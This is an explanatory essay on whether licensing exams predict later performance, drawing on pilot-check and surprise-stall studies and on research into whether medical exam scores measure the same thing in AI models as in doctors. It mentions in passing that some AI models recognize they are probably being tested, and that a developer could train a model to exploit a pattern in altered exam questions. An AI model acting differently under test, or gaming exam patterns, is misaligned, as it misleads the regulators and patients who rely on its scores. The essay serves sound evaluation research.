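After investigators accounted for other differences between pilots, practical test results no longer predicted accidents to a statistically significant degree (p = 0.17), according to the slides for the NTSB's *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents*. With only 72 accidents, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The age at which pilots earned their first certificate predicted accidents better. Those who started after 25 had 3.4 to 4.8 times the risk of those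 who started younger. The NTSB doubts that aging explains this. People who start young are often planning a flying career, so they train more intensively and later work under closer oversight.

A previous accident or incident was another warning sign, associated with about three times the risk. But only about one active pilot in 330 has an accident in a given year, so even triple that risk would be low for any one pilot. The individual risk was also low for medical students with poor conduct records.

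The study also found a flaw in the knowledge test. About 12 of its 60 questions are about weather, and a candidate who gets all 12 wrong can still score 80%. The NTSB wanted a minimum score on the weather questions alone. On the practical test, failing one area already means failing the whole test. Any exam with a single total score can hide a dangerous gap like this unless its designers set separate minimums.

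A flight school might be too lenient when it gives its own students the practical test. A later government study, *Effects of Training School Type and Examiner Type* (Knecht and Smith, 2013), found that private pilots tested by their own school had about the same later accident rate as those tested by an outside examiner. But the records showed the school and examiner for only 28.5% of the 7,342 pilots the study started with, all of whom had been in serious accidents. For some pilots, the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had different certificate numbers, and the FAA's records of schools and examiners went back only to 1995. To find out later whether its exam works, a regulator has to design its records so that researchers can match scores with outcomes.

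### Failed checks before the Colgan Air crash

On July 13, 2003, an engine failed on a small Air Sunshine airliner near the Bahamas. The pilot came down in the sea, and two passengers died. The pilot had failed nine practical tests over 15 years, and the NTSB noted that the rules set no limit on failures. In 2005, after a different accident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make airlines track pilots who had done badly in training and give them extra oversight.

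In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled back on the controls instead of pushing forward, and the crash killed 50 people. The captain had failed several practical tests and airline checks before passing them, and had not told Colgan about all of the failures. The NTSB concluded that no one had properly identified and corrected the captain's weaknesses in basic aircraft control and instrument flying. It called again for closer tracking and remedial training of pilots with such records.

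That account of this captain is plausible, but a single crash can't show that failed checks predict crashes. Someone would also have to count the captains with similar records who flew safely until they retired. The NTSB's recommendation doesn't depend on that count, because extra training costs little and does little harm to a pilot who doesn't need it.

The crash also changed what airline pilots practice. Simulator training had mostly stayed within normal flight, and a new law led the FAA to set a March 2019 deadline for US airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

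### Too few crashes to learn from

*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025) reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to about 0.14 per million in recent years. Accidents are now so rare that it is very hard to learn from them whether pilot tests work.

Suppose researchers followed 10,000 airline pilots for ten years, and each pilot made 400 flights a year. At the recent rate, five or six of them would be flying an aircraft that had a fatal accident. If 1,000 of the pilots had failed a check, and pilots who fail checks have twice the normal risk, the researchers could expect about 1.1 fatal accidents in that group, compared with 0.6 if their risk were normal. That difference would be too small to detect, and some of the accidents would be ones that no pilot could have prevented.

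In *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, Petitt (2018) describes how airline managers who measure safety by the absence of accidents see no numbers that justify better training until there is a crash.

Researchers therefore often use other outcomes. To find out whether new co-pilots with few flying hours were less competent than experienced ones, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) compared their results on simulator checks at three airlines. That is a sensible comparison, but it assumes that the checks measure competence. Research on the tests airlines and air forces use to select trainees has a similar limit. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mostly use success in flight training as the outcome, as Martinussen's did in 1996. They help an airline decide whom to train, but they can't show who will make a fatal mistake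 20 years later.

Records of ordinary flights might be a better criterion. Many airlines collect data that would reveal smaller errors, such as approaching a runway too fast, and these errors are common enough to count. But airlines generally keep the data confidential, and pilots might object if examiners could see it.

### A test of pilots' judgment

Some researchers have tried to test private pilots' judgment directly. In *Evaluating the Decision-Making Skills of General Aviation Pilots* (1998), Driskill, Weissmuller and colleagues wrote 51 short scenarios and asked pilots to rank four options for each from best to worst. David Hunter, a co-author, published a later version of the test in 2003. Pilots who agreed more with the experts' answers reported fewer hazardous events in their own flying, such as running dangerously low on fuel.

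This is encouraging, because near misses are much more common than crashes and scores on a test of judgment ought to be related to them. But the pilots were recalling events from before the test, so the result doesn't show that the scores predict anything. Some pilots may also have forgotten their near misses or never noticed them.

A written test may also miss part of what pilots mean by judgment. OGHFA's human factors briefing note *Pilot judgment and expertise* cites a definition that includes the motivation to choose a suitable course of action, along with skill and knowledge. Turning back is easier to choose on a written test than at dusk, 20 minutes from home, with a passenger who has to be at work in the morning.

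### The same emergency without warning

In 2013, Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published the best-known experiment on this question. They tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic 747 simulator, using emergencies that airline pilots practice regularly: a stall, an engine failure on takeoff, and wind shear (a sudden change in wind that is especially dangerous near the ground).

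*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) describes a study of 18 pilots. All of them responded correctly at first, when each emergency appeared just as it does in training. When the same emergencies appeared in circumstances they had not practiced, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors.

Geven's explanation is that pilots in a drill already know what the emergency is and only have to carry out the response, whereas in flight they first have to recognize it. The chest-pain question has the same weakness, because it gives the candidate only the relevant symptoms.

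If the first round had been a licensing exam, all 18 pilots would have received full marks, and their scores would not have shown which of them would struggle later. It is less clear how much of the trouble came from surprise and how much from the unfamiliar circumstances. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) note in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

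In a larger study, *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (2014), Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues briefed 45 airline pilots on the new stall procedure, then asked them to fly a supposed familiarization approach to an airport near Washington. At 2,100 feet, a violent tailwind stalled the simulated aircraft. Every pilot reported being surprised. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. But the researchers didn't test the pilots on the same stall with advance notice, so the poor results might partly reflect that the pilots hadn't yet learned the new procedure well.

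Landman and colleagues designed their experiment to fill both gaps. They taught 20 airline pilots the stall procedure and had them practice recoveries in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. In one test, the researchers told the pilot that the stall would happen at a certain landmark. In the other, they said that the next part of the session was about illusions of movement, and as the stall began, they asked the pilot to look down at a chart and rate how sick they felt. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

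| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Controlled the nose well enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim, which helps hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

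On average, pilots completed 2.3 of the four steps when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they didn't, and no pilot did better when surprised. They also took longer to respond to the unexpected stall, 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0, though some of the extra time must have come from looking away from the instruments.

All 20 pilots recovered from the surprise stall in the simulator, though they lost about 1,700 feet of altitude on average, compared with 1,500 in the expected stall. The researchers hadn't trained them to full proficiency, as the middling results for the expected stall show, and they accept that thorough training might protect pilots against surprise. The experiment shows that pilots follow a recently learned procedure much less closely when surprised, and the extra 200 feet could matter near the ground.

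For an examiner, the differences between pilots may be more troubling than the average. Five of the 20 completed three fewer steps when the stall surprised them. They must have completed at least three of the four when they expected it, which put them above average, and at most one when they didn't. An examiner who saw only the announced stall would have had no reason to worry about them. If everyone's performance had fallen by the same amount, an announced test would still have picked out the best pilots, and a regulator could have allowed for the fall by raising the pass mark.

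Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise from startle. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as a loud bang. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) found in simulated flights that startle can slow pilots' thinking. Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expects and what happens, and they have to work out what is going on before they can act. In the stall experiment, pilots' heart rates rose about equally in both conditions, and they didn't report significantly more anxiety when surprised. Their main difficulty was probably understanding the situation, not panic. An AI agent presumably can't be startled, but it could still misread an unexpected situation.

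### Making the test less predictable

If predictable checks overstate how well pilots will cope, regulators could make them less predictable, but they have a good reason to hesitate. Landman (2018) notes that the rules for type-rating checks require standardized scenarios, which makes the checks fairly easy to anticipate. In Kane's terms, giving every candidate the same conditions supports the scoring inference by making scores comparable, but it weakens extrapolation because real emergencies don't follow a standard form.

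Landman's 2018 experiment suggests that a test can fail to reveal serious differences in how pilots handle surprises. Twenty airline pilots learned to fly an unfamiliar aircraft in a simulator, some through predictable exercises and others through varied, unpredictable ones. The news site PsyPost reports that the second group then used the throttle and airspeed more effectively in a surprise situation. The two groups did not differ significantly on the control tests, so an examiner who gave only those tests would probably have concluded that both kinds of training worked equally well. With so few pilots, though, the control tests could also have missed a real difference.

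The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, recommends varying the type and timing of events in pilots' simulator training. But variety has limits as a way to test pilots, because they know that something will probably go wrong in a simulator, much as some AI models recognize that they are probably being tested. Landman and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by telling pilots about a second half of the session that did not exist. An examiner would struggle to repeat this deception, because pilots would tell each other about it.

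No test could include every surprise a pilot might face, either. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (2022) that advanced aircraft can now get into too many different states for anyone to write a checklist for each. They expect the remaining emergencies to become rarer and more varied as automation improves, so pilots will increasingly have to solve problems they haven't been trained for.

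The US Navy relies partly on trust when it qualifies pilots. According to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, a commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. The dissertation also analyzes flight tests of an autonomous system doing a job that the Navy reserves for qualified pilots. The system could do the job under controlled conditions, but it failed in conditions that its designers had not anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgment.

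## Does the same exam score mean the same thing for an AI?

The evidence linking exam scores to later performance in medicine, law and aviation all comes from people. If an AI agent matches a doctor's score, that is decent evidence that it has the knowledge the exam tests. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent will act with a patient, because people who can pass also have many abilities that the exam doesn't test, and an AI may lack them. Many models' scores also fall sharply when researchers change the form of a question, though most of the models in those experiments are now old.

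### What a medical exam never has to ask

A few hundred questions can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated. Psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People also learn many skills together in training. A student who learned on a hospital ward that relief from an antacid doesn't rule out a heart attack has probably also seen how frightened patients play down their pain and learned whom to phone.

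Exam writers can therefore leave a great deal out. They take common sense, eyesight, decent motives and years of training for granted, and with medical graduates they are nearly always right. They don't check whether a candidate wants patients to live, would notice that the chart on the screen belongs to someone else, or understands that a woman who says she is fine while gripping the bed rail probably isn't.

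An AI agent might have any of these qualities, but its exam score is little evidence that it does. According to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got more than 95% on Japan's national medical exam. Their main errors were choosing too many options and mixing up left and right on X-rays and CT scans. The second error is odd for a candidate who answers nearly everything else correctly, and in a hospital it could lead to a chest drain in the wrong side of a patient's chest.

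Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a regulator sometimes needs to know why a system acted, as well as what it did. A self-driving car might speed because it has the wrong limit stored for that road, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. An examiner rarely has to ask why a human candidate chose the electrocardiogram in the chest-pain question, because there is only one likely reason. An AI could choose it after working out that the patient may be having a heart attack, or because exam questions that mention pressure behind the breastbone usually have that answer. It gets the point either way, but if it relied on the wording, it could fail to choose the test for a patient who describes the feeling differently.

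In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes an agent's behavior from its "cognitive properties," such as being responsible or ethical. On this view, an agent can have these properties only if it acts intentionally, understands and respects the norms that govern it, and bears the consequences of its actions. Sifakis thinks humans meet these conditions and current AI systems don't, and criticizes researchers for testing for these properties by looking only at behavior. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can act intentionally, and a licensing board doesn't have to settle that question. But the condition about consequences matters in practice, because an AI has no career to lose if it cuts corners.

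### Equal scores, unequal judgment

A regulator who reads a doctor's score and an AI's score the same way is assuming what testing specialists call measurement invariance. A test has it if candidates with the same amount of the quality have the same chance of each result, whichever group they come from. In symbols:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the candidate's answers, ξ is the hidden quality (such as judgment), y is a particular amount of it, and g is the group. F describes how likely each result is. The equation means that once we know how much judgment a candidate has, learning that the candidate is an AI shouldn't change the score we expect.

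Researchers often check this with a simple model of each question:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here αᵢ is the starting level for question i, λᵢ is how much the score on that question rises with the quality being measured, and εᵢ is everything else, including luck. If α or λ differs between doctors and AI agents, the same score means different things for each.

Suppose judgment is rated from 0 to 10, and doctors score on average 50 plus 5 points for each unit of judgment. AI agents remember more facts, so they score 75 plus 2 points per unit. A score of 80 would then mean a judgment of 6 for a doctor but 2.5 for an agent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Bergman's rule that an AI must reach the human median works as intended only if doctors and agents with the same judgment get similar scores.

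Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to language models with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. They argue that a model's score on a human test doesn't show that it has the human trait until someone has checked for invariance, meaning that the test measures the same trait in models as in people.

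Personality questionnaires fail the check badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models took a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five traits the questionnaire measures in people. A common statistic for a test's reliability could still be good, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

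Medical questions have right answers, so they should transfer from people to AI better than personality questions, and to some extent they do. In *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, Kirchberger (2026) gave all 316 questions of a German medical licensing exam to two fast models, GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both correctly answered about 99% of the questions that students find easiest, but only about 80% of those that students find hardest. The questions that are difficult for students and for these models evidently overlap to some extent.

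Both models scored 91.5%, with 27 mistakes each. They shared 16 of these mistakes, but would have shared only two or three if the mistakes had fallen at random. Each model also missed 11 questions that the other got right. A regulator who saw only the two identical scores wouldn't know how far the models' mistakes overlapped.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human order of question difficulty, though how much varies widely from test to test. Models often match people poorly on how hard the questions are in absolute terms. In one example, the typical error was 1.9 on a scale where the questions ran from −2 to 2. This complicates licensing, because a pass mark is an absolute level.

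An AI's exam score can depend more on the instructions than on its knowledge. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* that some models tended to repeat a sample answer that earlier researchers had put in their instructions. With simpler instructions and a restriction on the form of the answer, the medical model Meditron3-70B went from 17% to 56% on the same exams. The best model in the study scored about 75% under both setups. A low score can therefore mislead too, although refusing a license to a capable agent does less harm than licensing an unfit one.

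### Misunderstandings no student would have

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue formally that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

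Let 𝒳 be all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation, f, labels each piece valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, including wrong ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which every wrong interpretation in Fₕ gives at least one wrong answer, so a person who answers all of them correctly must hold f\*. A good exam consists of keystones.

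If the ways language models might interpret a concept are the same as the ways people might, the exam works for models too. If they differ, a model might answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

They conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. Their definitions don't require quite that much. An exam would still work for a model with misunderstandings no person ever had, as long as each one caused a wrong answer somewhere on the exam. But exam writers choose questions to catch students' mistakes, so it would take luck for the same questions to catch all the misunderstandings that only models have.

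To see whether potemkins occur, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They gave correct definitions 94% of the time. The researchers then had the models use the concepts they had defined correctly:

- When the models had to produce a new example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed least often (23%) and Qwen2-VL most often (62%).
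- When they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.
- When they had to say whether an example fit, the rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. That amounts to a wrong answer a little more than a quarter of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then correctly said that its own lines didn't rhyme.

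The researchers also asked models to write an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while the newer o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. Some of the inconsistency may disappear as models improve. But DeepSeek-R1, which also rarely contradicted itself, was no better than average at producing examples and worse than average at editing them.

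The researchers didn't give people the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to AI. They show examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme scheme example is convincing. But plenty of economics students can define a Nash equilibrium and then fail to construct a game with exactly one. Defining a concept is also a much easier test than a real exam, although when the researchers simulated a longer test by adding classification questions, the models' later performance improved only modestly.

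There is some evidence of the same problem in medicine. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examined the reasons that open models gave for their answers to 108 questions from the Spanish exam for residency places. The models often chose the right option but rejected another for a wrong reason, and their confidence didn't reflect these errors. A version of one model with extra medical training made such errors about as often as the ordinary version. An AI graded the reasons and made some mistakes, so the exact rate is uncertain. A multiple-choice exam gives full marks for such answers, but the same wrong reason could matter for a later patient who does have the rejected diagnosis.

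### Questions the model may have seen

Developers train models on much of the public internet, which contains many old exams, so a model's training data may include an exam question and its answer. Researchers call this contamination.

Training on the exam questions doesn't seem to explain much of the Polish results. Lasik and colleagues estimated how much of the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams had been in models' training data. For one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the estimate was about 9% for the 2015 exams and 10% for the 2026 exams. The training data should have included far less of the newest exams than of exams that had been public for 11 years, so most of the 10% is probably noise.

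A licensing board could largely avoid contamination by writing new questions and keeping them secret, as the owners of medical exams already try to do. It would have more trouble preventing a model from benefiting from general practice at taking tests. People who write multiple-choice questions leave patterns in them without noticing, and a model that has processed a huge number of these questions can learn the patterns.

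*PersianMedQA* (2025) tested whether models could pick the right answers to Persian medical questions when shown only the four options. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 35.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It did best in medical ethics, at 46.8%. Options that mention patient autonomy or informed consent tend to be right, and options that involve keeping information from a patient tend to be wrong. An experienced student could probably beat 25% as well. But ethics questions are among the few on a medical exam that are supposed to test judgment, and the model got almost half of them right without seeing the questions.

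Cronbach and Meehl's test for coaching applies to AI models too. An exam measures poorly if practice improves the scores but not the work. Sühr and colleagues suggest giving every model the same extra training on exam-style questions before comparing them, which would be hard to do with people. Differences in practice would then no longer affect the ranking.

### When researchers change the questions

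Researchers can also test whether a model relies on familiar patterns by changing a question without changing its medical content. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers." A clinician checked 100 altered questions and confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The researchers reasoned that a model that had worked out what was wrong with the patient should still get the question right.

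| Model | Correct out of 68, original | Correct out of 68, altered | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and their scores fell much less than the rest. The study is small, so the true drop for DeepSeek-R1 could be from about 3 to 19 points.

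No doctors took the altered questions, and they might also have done worse. Medical exams usually ask for the best option, which isn't always a perfect one. A candidate who sees "None of the other answers" has to decide whether every other option is bad enough to reject, which is harder than spotting the best one. These models' scores depended heavily on the form of the question. Bedi and colleagues conclude that models should stay in supporting roles under human oversight until they hold up in new situations. That advice is sensible, but it would be better supported if we knew that doctors' scores hold up on the altered questions.

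An even smaller change had a smaller effect. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) left the MedQA questions unchanged but told 16 models that more than one option could be correct. The median score fell from 86% to 80%. Four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) still scored above 90%, while three others lost more than 35%.

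Lasik and colleagues came closest to repeating Bedi's test on 2026 models, testing 21 of them on altered Polish exams. In some questions they removed the correct option, much as Bedi's team had done. In others, where the original options were combinations such as "statements 1 and 3," they asked the models to list the correct statements themselves. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, got 77% of the original questions right and 47% of the altered ones.

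Part of that fall comes from harder scoring. A model that guesses among five options is right 20% of the time. If it has to name the exact set of true statements out of five, there are 31 possible answers, and a guess is right about 3% of the time. A candidate who knows whether four of the five statements are true could often find the right combination in the original version, but would now get no credit without also getting the fifth right.

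The altered questions also had a pattern. A small model called MediPhi scored slightly higher on the altered Polish exams because it tended to pick "None of the answers is correct." A developer who knew that a licensing board altered questions this way could train a model to pick that answer.

Lasik and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of Bedi's experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. Since the scores of early 2025's reasoning models fell the least, those of today's best models may fall very little. A licensing board could test this in an afternoon. It should also give the altered questions to a few hundred doctors, which would take longer but would show how large a drop is normal.

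### Writing an exam for AI

If human exams fit AI badly, the obvious alternative is to write new ones, as Bressman and colleagues propose. Sühr and colleagues make the general case for this. They want researchers to define qualities on which models really differ, write questions for those qualities, calibrate the questions on a sample of models, and then check whether the scores predict how models behave. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for AI, and some useful traits may have no human counterpart.

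They also warn about "false certification," in which people trust a model too much because it passed a human exam. They mention models' bar exam scores alongside three lawyers whom a court punished for citing cases an AI had made up. The lawyers' example shows how misplaced trust can do harm, though it doesn't show that the exam scores caused that trust.

Their own list of unsolved problems suggests that a good AI exam is some way off. Testers calibrate a human exam on a sample of the people who will take it, but it isn't clear what the equivalent sample would be for AI. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but developers had built many of them from the same few originals. Researchers disagree about whether a model is like one person or a whole population, since its answers can change with its instructions. The models may also change before testers finish calibrating the exam.

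Existing AI tests don't offer much to build on. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks researchers use to compare AI models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing results, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

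Their review also gives a good example of how a human exam can mislead. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore won't predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers, which language models have tended to struggle with.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked benchmarks against each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models similarly, and a benchmark that measures something else should rank them differently. Cronbach and Meehl described the same kind of check for anxiety.

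Benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities mostly ranked the models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks often disagreed, even when they used the same name for what they measured. A shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, ranked models in an order closer to that of a reasoning test than to those of other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. An exam for judgment could easily have the same flaw, with scores that mostly reflect general ability.

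Desai and colleagues say that safety may consist of several different things that needn't go together, so the disagreement among safety benchmarks doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Judgment may also consist of several different things that needn't go together.

A test written specifically for AI may not predict its behavior either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* presents a personality test designed for language models, but across 25 models, the models' descriptions of themselves still didn't fully match how they acted.

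### Does an AI have to think like a person?

Defenders of exams can fairly reply to much of this that an agent can do a job well without thinking like a human. People accept autopilots, which hold an aircraft's altitude without doing anything like what a pilot's brain does. A patient with chest pain needs an electrocardiogram and has little reason to care how the agent decided to order one. Measurement invariance requires only that the same score reflect the same amount of the quality being measured, however the candidate produced the answers.

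Models' abilities also seem to be correlated. When researchers apply factor analysis, the statistical method psychologists use to look for general intelligence, one factor explains much of the difference between models. This fits with the agreement Desai and colleagues found among ability benchmarks. If a model that does well on one test usually does well on others, an exam score might after all be evidence of abilities the exam doesn't test.

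The best medical evidence for the reply comes from Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*. They gave 71 AI models 1,100 questions on topics from the US licensing exam. They then used statistical estimates of each question's difficulty and each AI's ability to predict whether an AI would get an unseen question right, and 83% of the predictions were correct. Some of these predictions were easy, since nearly every AI gets the simplest questions right. But the AIs' rankings also partly carried over to other medical tests. For any two AIs, the one that ranked higher on the exam questions also ranked higher on a test of medical safety about 78% of the time, and in experts' preferences about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

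In the same study, however, Luo and colleagues checked whether the questions on each topic measured a single ability before making their final predictions, and only 645 of the 1,100 did so well enough to keep. Communication skills did worst, with 31 of 100 questions kept. Of the topics tested, it is also the closest to the skill of finding out about the nausea that the patient with chest pain hasn't mentioned.

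Model size probably explains much of why models' scores on different tests rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor behind the scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Bigger models do better at nearly everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely related among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary among children in the same class.

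Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size first and then looks for separate abilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on new tasks better than a rival method that relied on size. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general factor from their comparisons, so size could also partly explain why their ability benchmarks agreed.

The agents that apply for a license will probably all be large and score near the top, like the four models that took the Japanese exam. The correlation across models of every size is therefore little help in predicting which applicant is safer. This is range restriction again, and it is probably more severe than for doctors because the top models' scores are so close together.

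Given this reply, a high score is still good evidence that an AI will do well on other written medical questions, especially compared with a model that scored much lower. It doesn't show that the AI is as safe as a doctor with the same score, because the rankings only compare models with each other. It also doesn't show that the AI can do what exam writers take for granted in people, such as noticing that it has the wrong patient's chart, because the factor analyses only cover how written tests relate to each other.

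A licensing board could test for invariance by giving doctors and agents the same exam, then having both handle the same set of realistic cases. Experienced physicians would mark the decisions without knowing who made them. If doctors and agents with equal exam scores got equal marks, the board could interpret their scores the same way, at least for cases of that kind. The board would need agents with a wide range of scores from many different developers, since testing 50 versions of the same model would add little to testing one.

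## Do AI exam scores predict performance in real work?

AI exam scores probably predict performance in real work to some extent, but nobody has enough data to say how well. Nearly every leading AI model now passes written medical licensing exams, so passing no longer distinguishes them. In the few studies that compare exam answers with real or realistic cases, models did much worse on the cases, though many of those models are now old. AI has done well with real patients in some studies, but clinicians still made the treatment decisions.

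### Nearly every leading model passes

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026) tested 14 models on the 1,273 test questions from MedQA, the collection of US-style licensing questions that Bedi's team altered. Every model scored above 60%, the passing mark for humans. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, with 94.7% each, compared with 87% for human experts. The best model score was about 60% in 2022 and 86.5% in 2023. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, which would presumably score at least as well.

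Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the lowest score, 67.5%. That is still above the pass mark, although few people would let the model treat patients.

Models that anyone can download also do well on Japan's licensing exam. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that three of them answered 383 or 384 of the 400 questions on the 2026 exam correctly. One of the three, DeepSeek V3.2, can't process images, yet it got 89 of the questions with pictures right. Kimi K2.6, which was given the pictures, got 93. A candidate can evidently answer most of these questions from the text alone, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

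In the best-known result in law, GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile of human candidates on the Uniform Bar Exam. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) recounts that result and reports that a much smaller model got only 52% on the US exams for nuclear reactor operators before any special preparation. The internet has much less text about running a reactor than about medicine or law.

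In medicine, the top scores are now too close together to rank the models. The best four models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study were within nine questions of each other, and chance could move any of their scores by more than that. Across MedQA and three other sets of medical questions, all 12 main models got the same 47% of questions right and the same 3.5% wrong, so about half the questions didn't help to separate the models. The leading models would probably also all reach the human median that Bergman's plan requires.

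Removing the answer options separated the models a little better. The average score fell from 82% to 51%, and the larger models' lead over smaller ones from the same companies grew from 10 to 13 points. Some exam questions are hard to answer without the options, and no doctors tried them that way, so the lower score doesn't show that the models know less than doctors.

### From exam questions to hospital records

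Norcini's team matched doctors' exam scores with hospital records. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues tried something similar for AI in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025). They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they searched a large academic medical center's records for ten notes in which a doctor had put that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then had the models make the decision in those cases.

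The table's last column is calculated from the other three, assuming that the hospital accuracy covers the cases matched to every question. Its values are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | Exam questions right | Hospital cases right | Cases right when the model got the matching exam question right | Cases right when it got the exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
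| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

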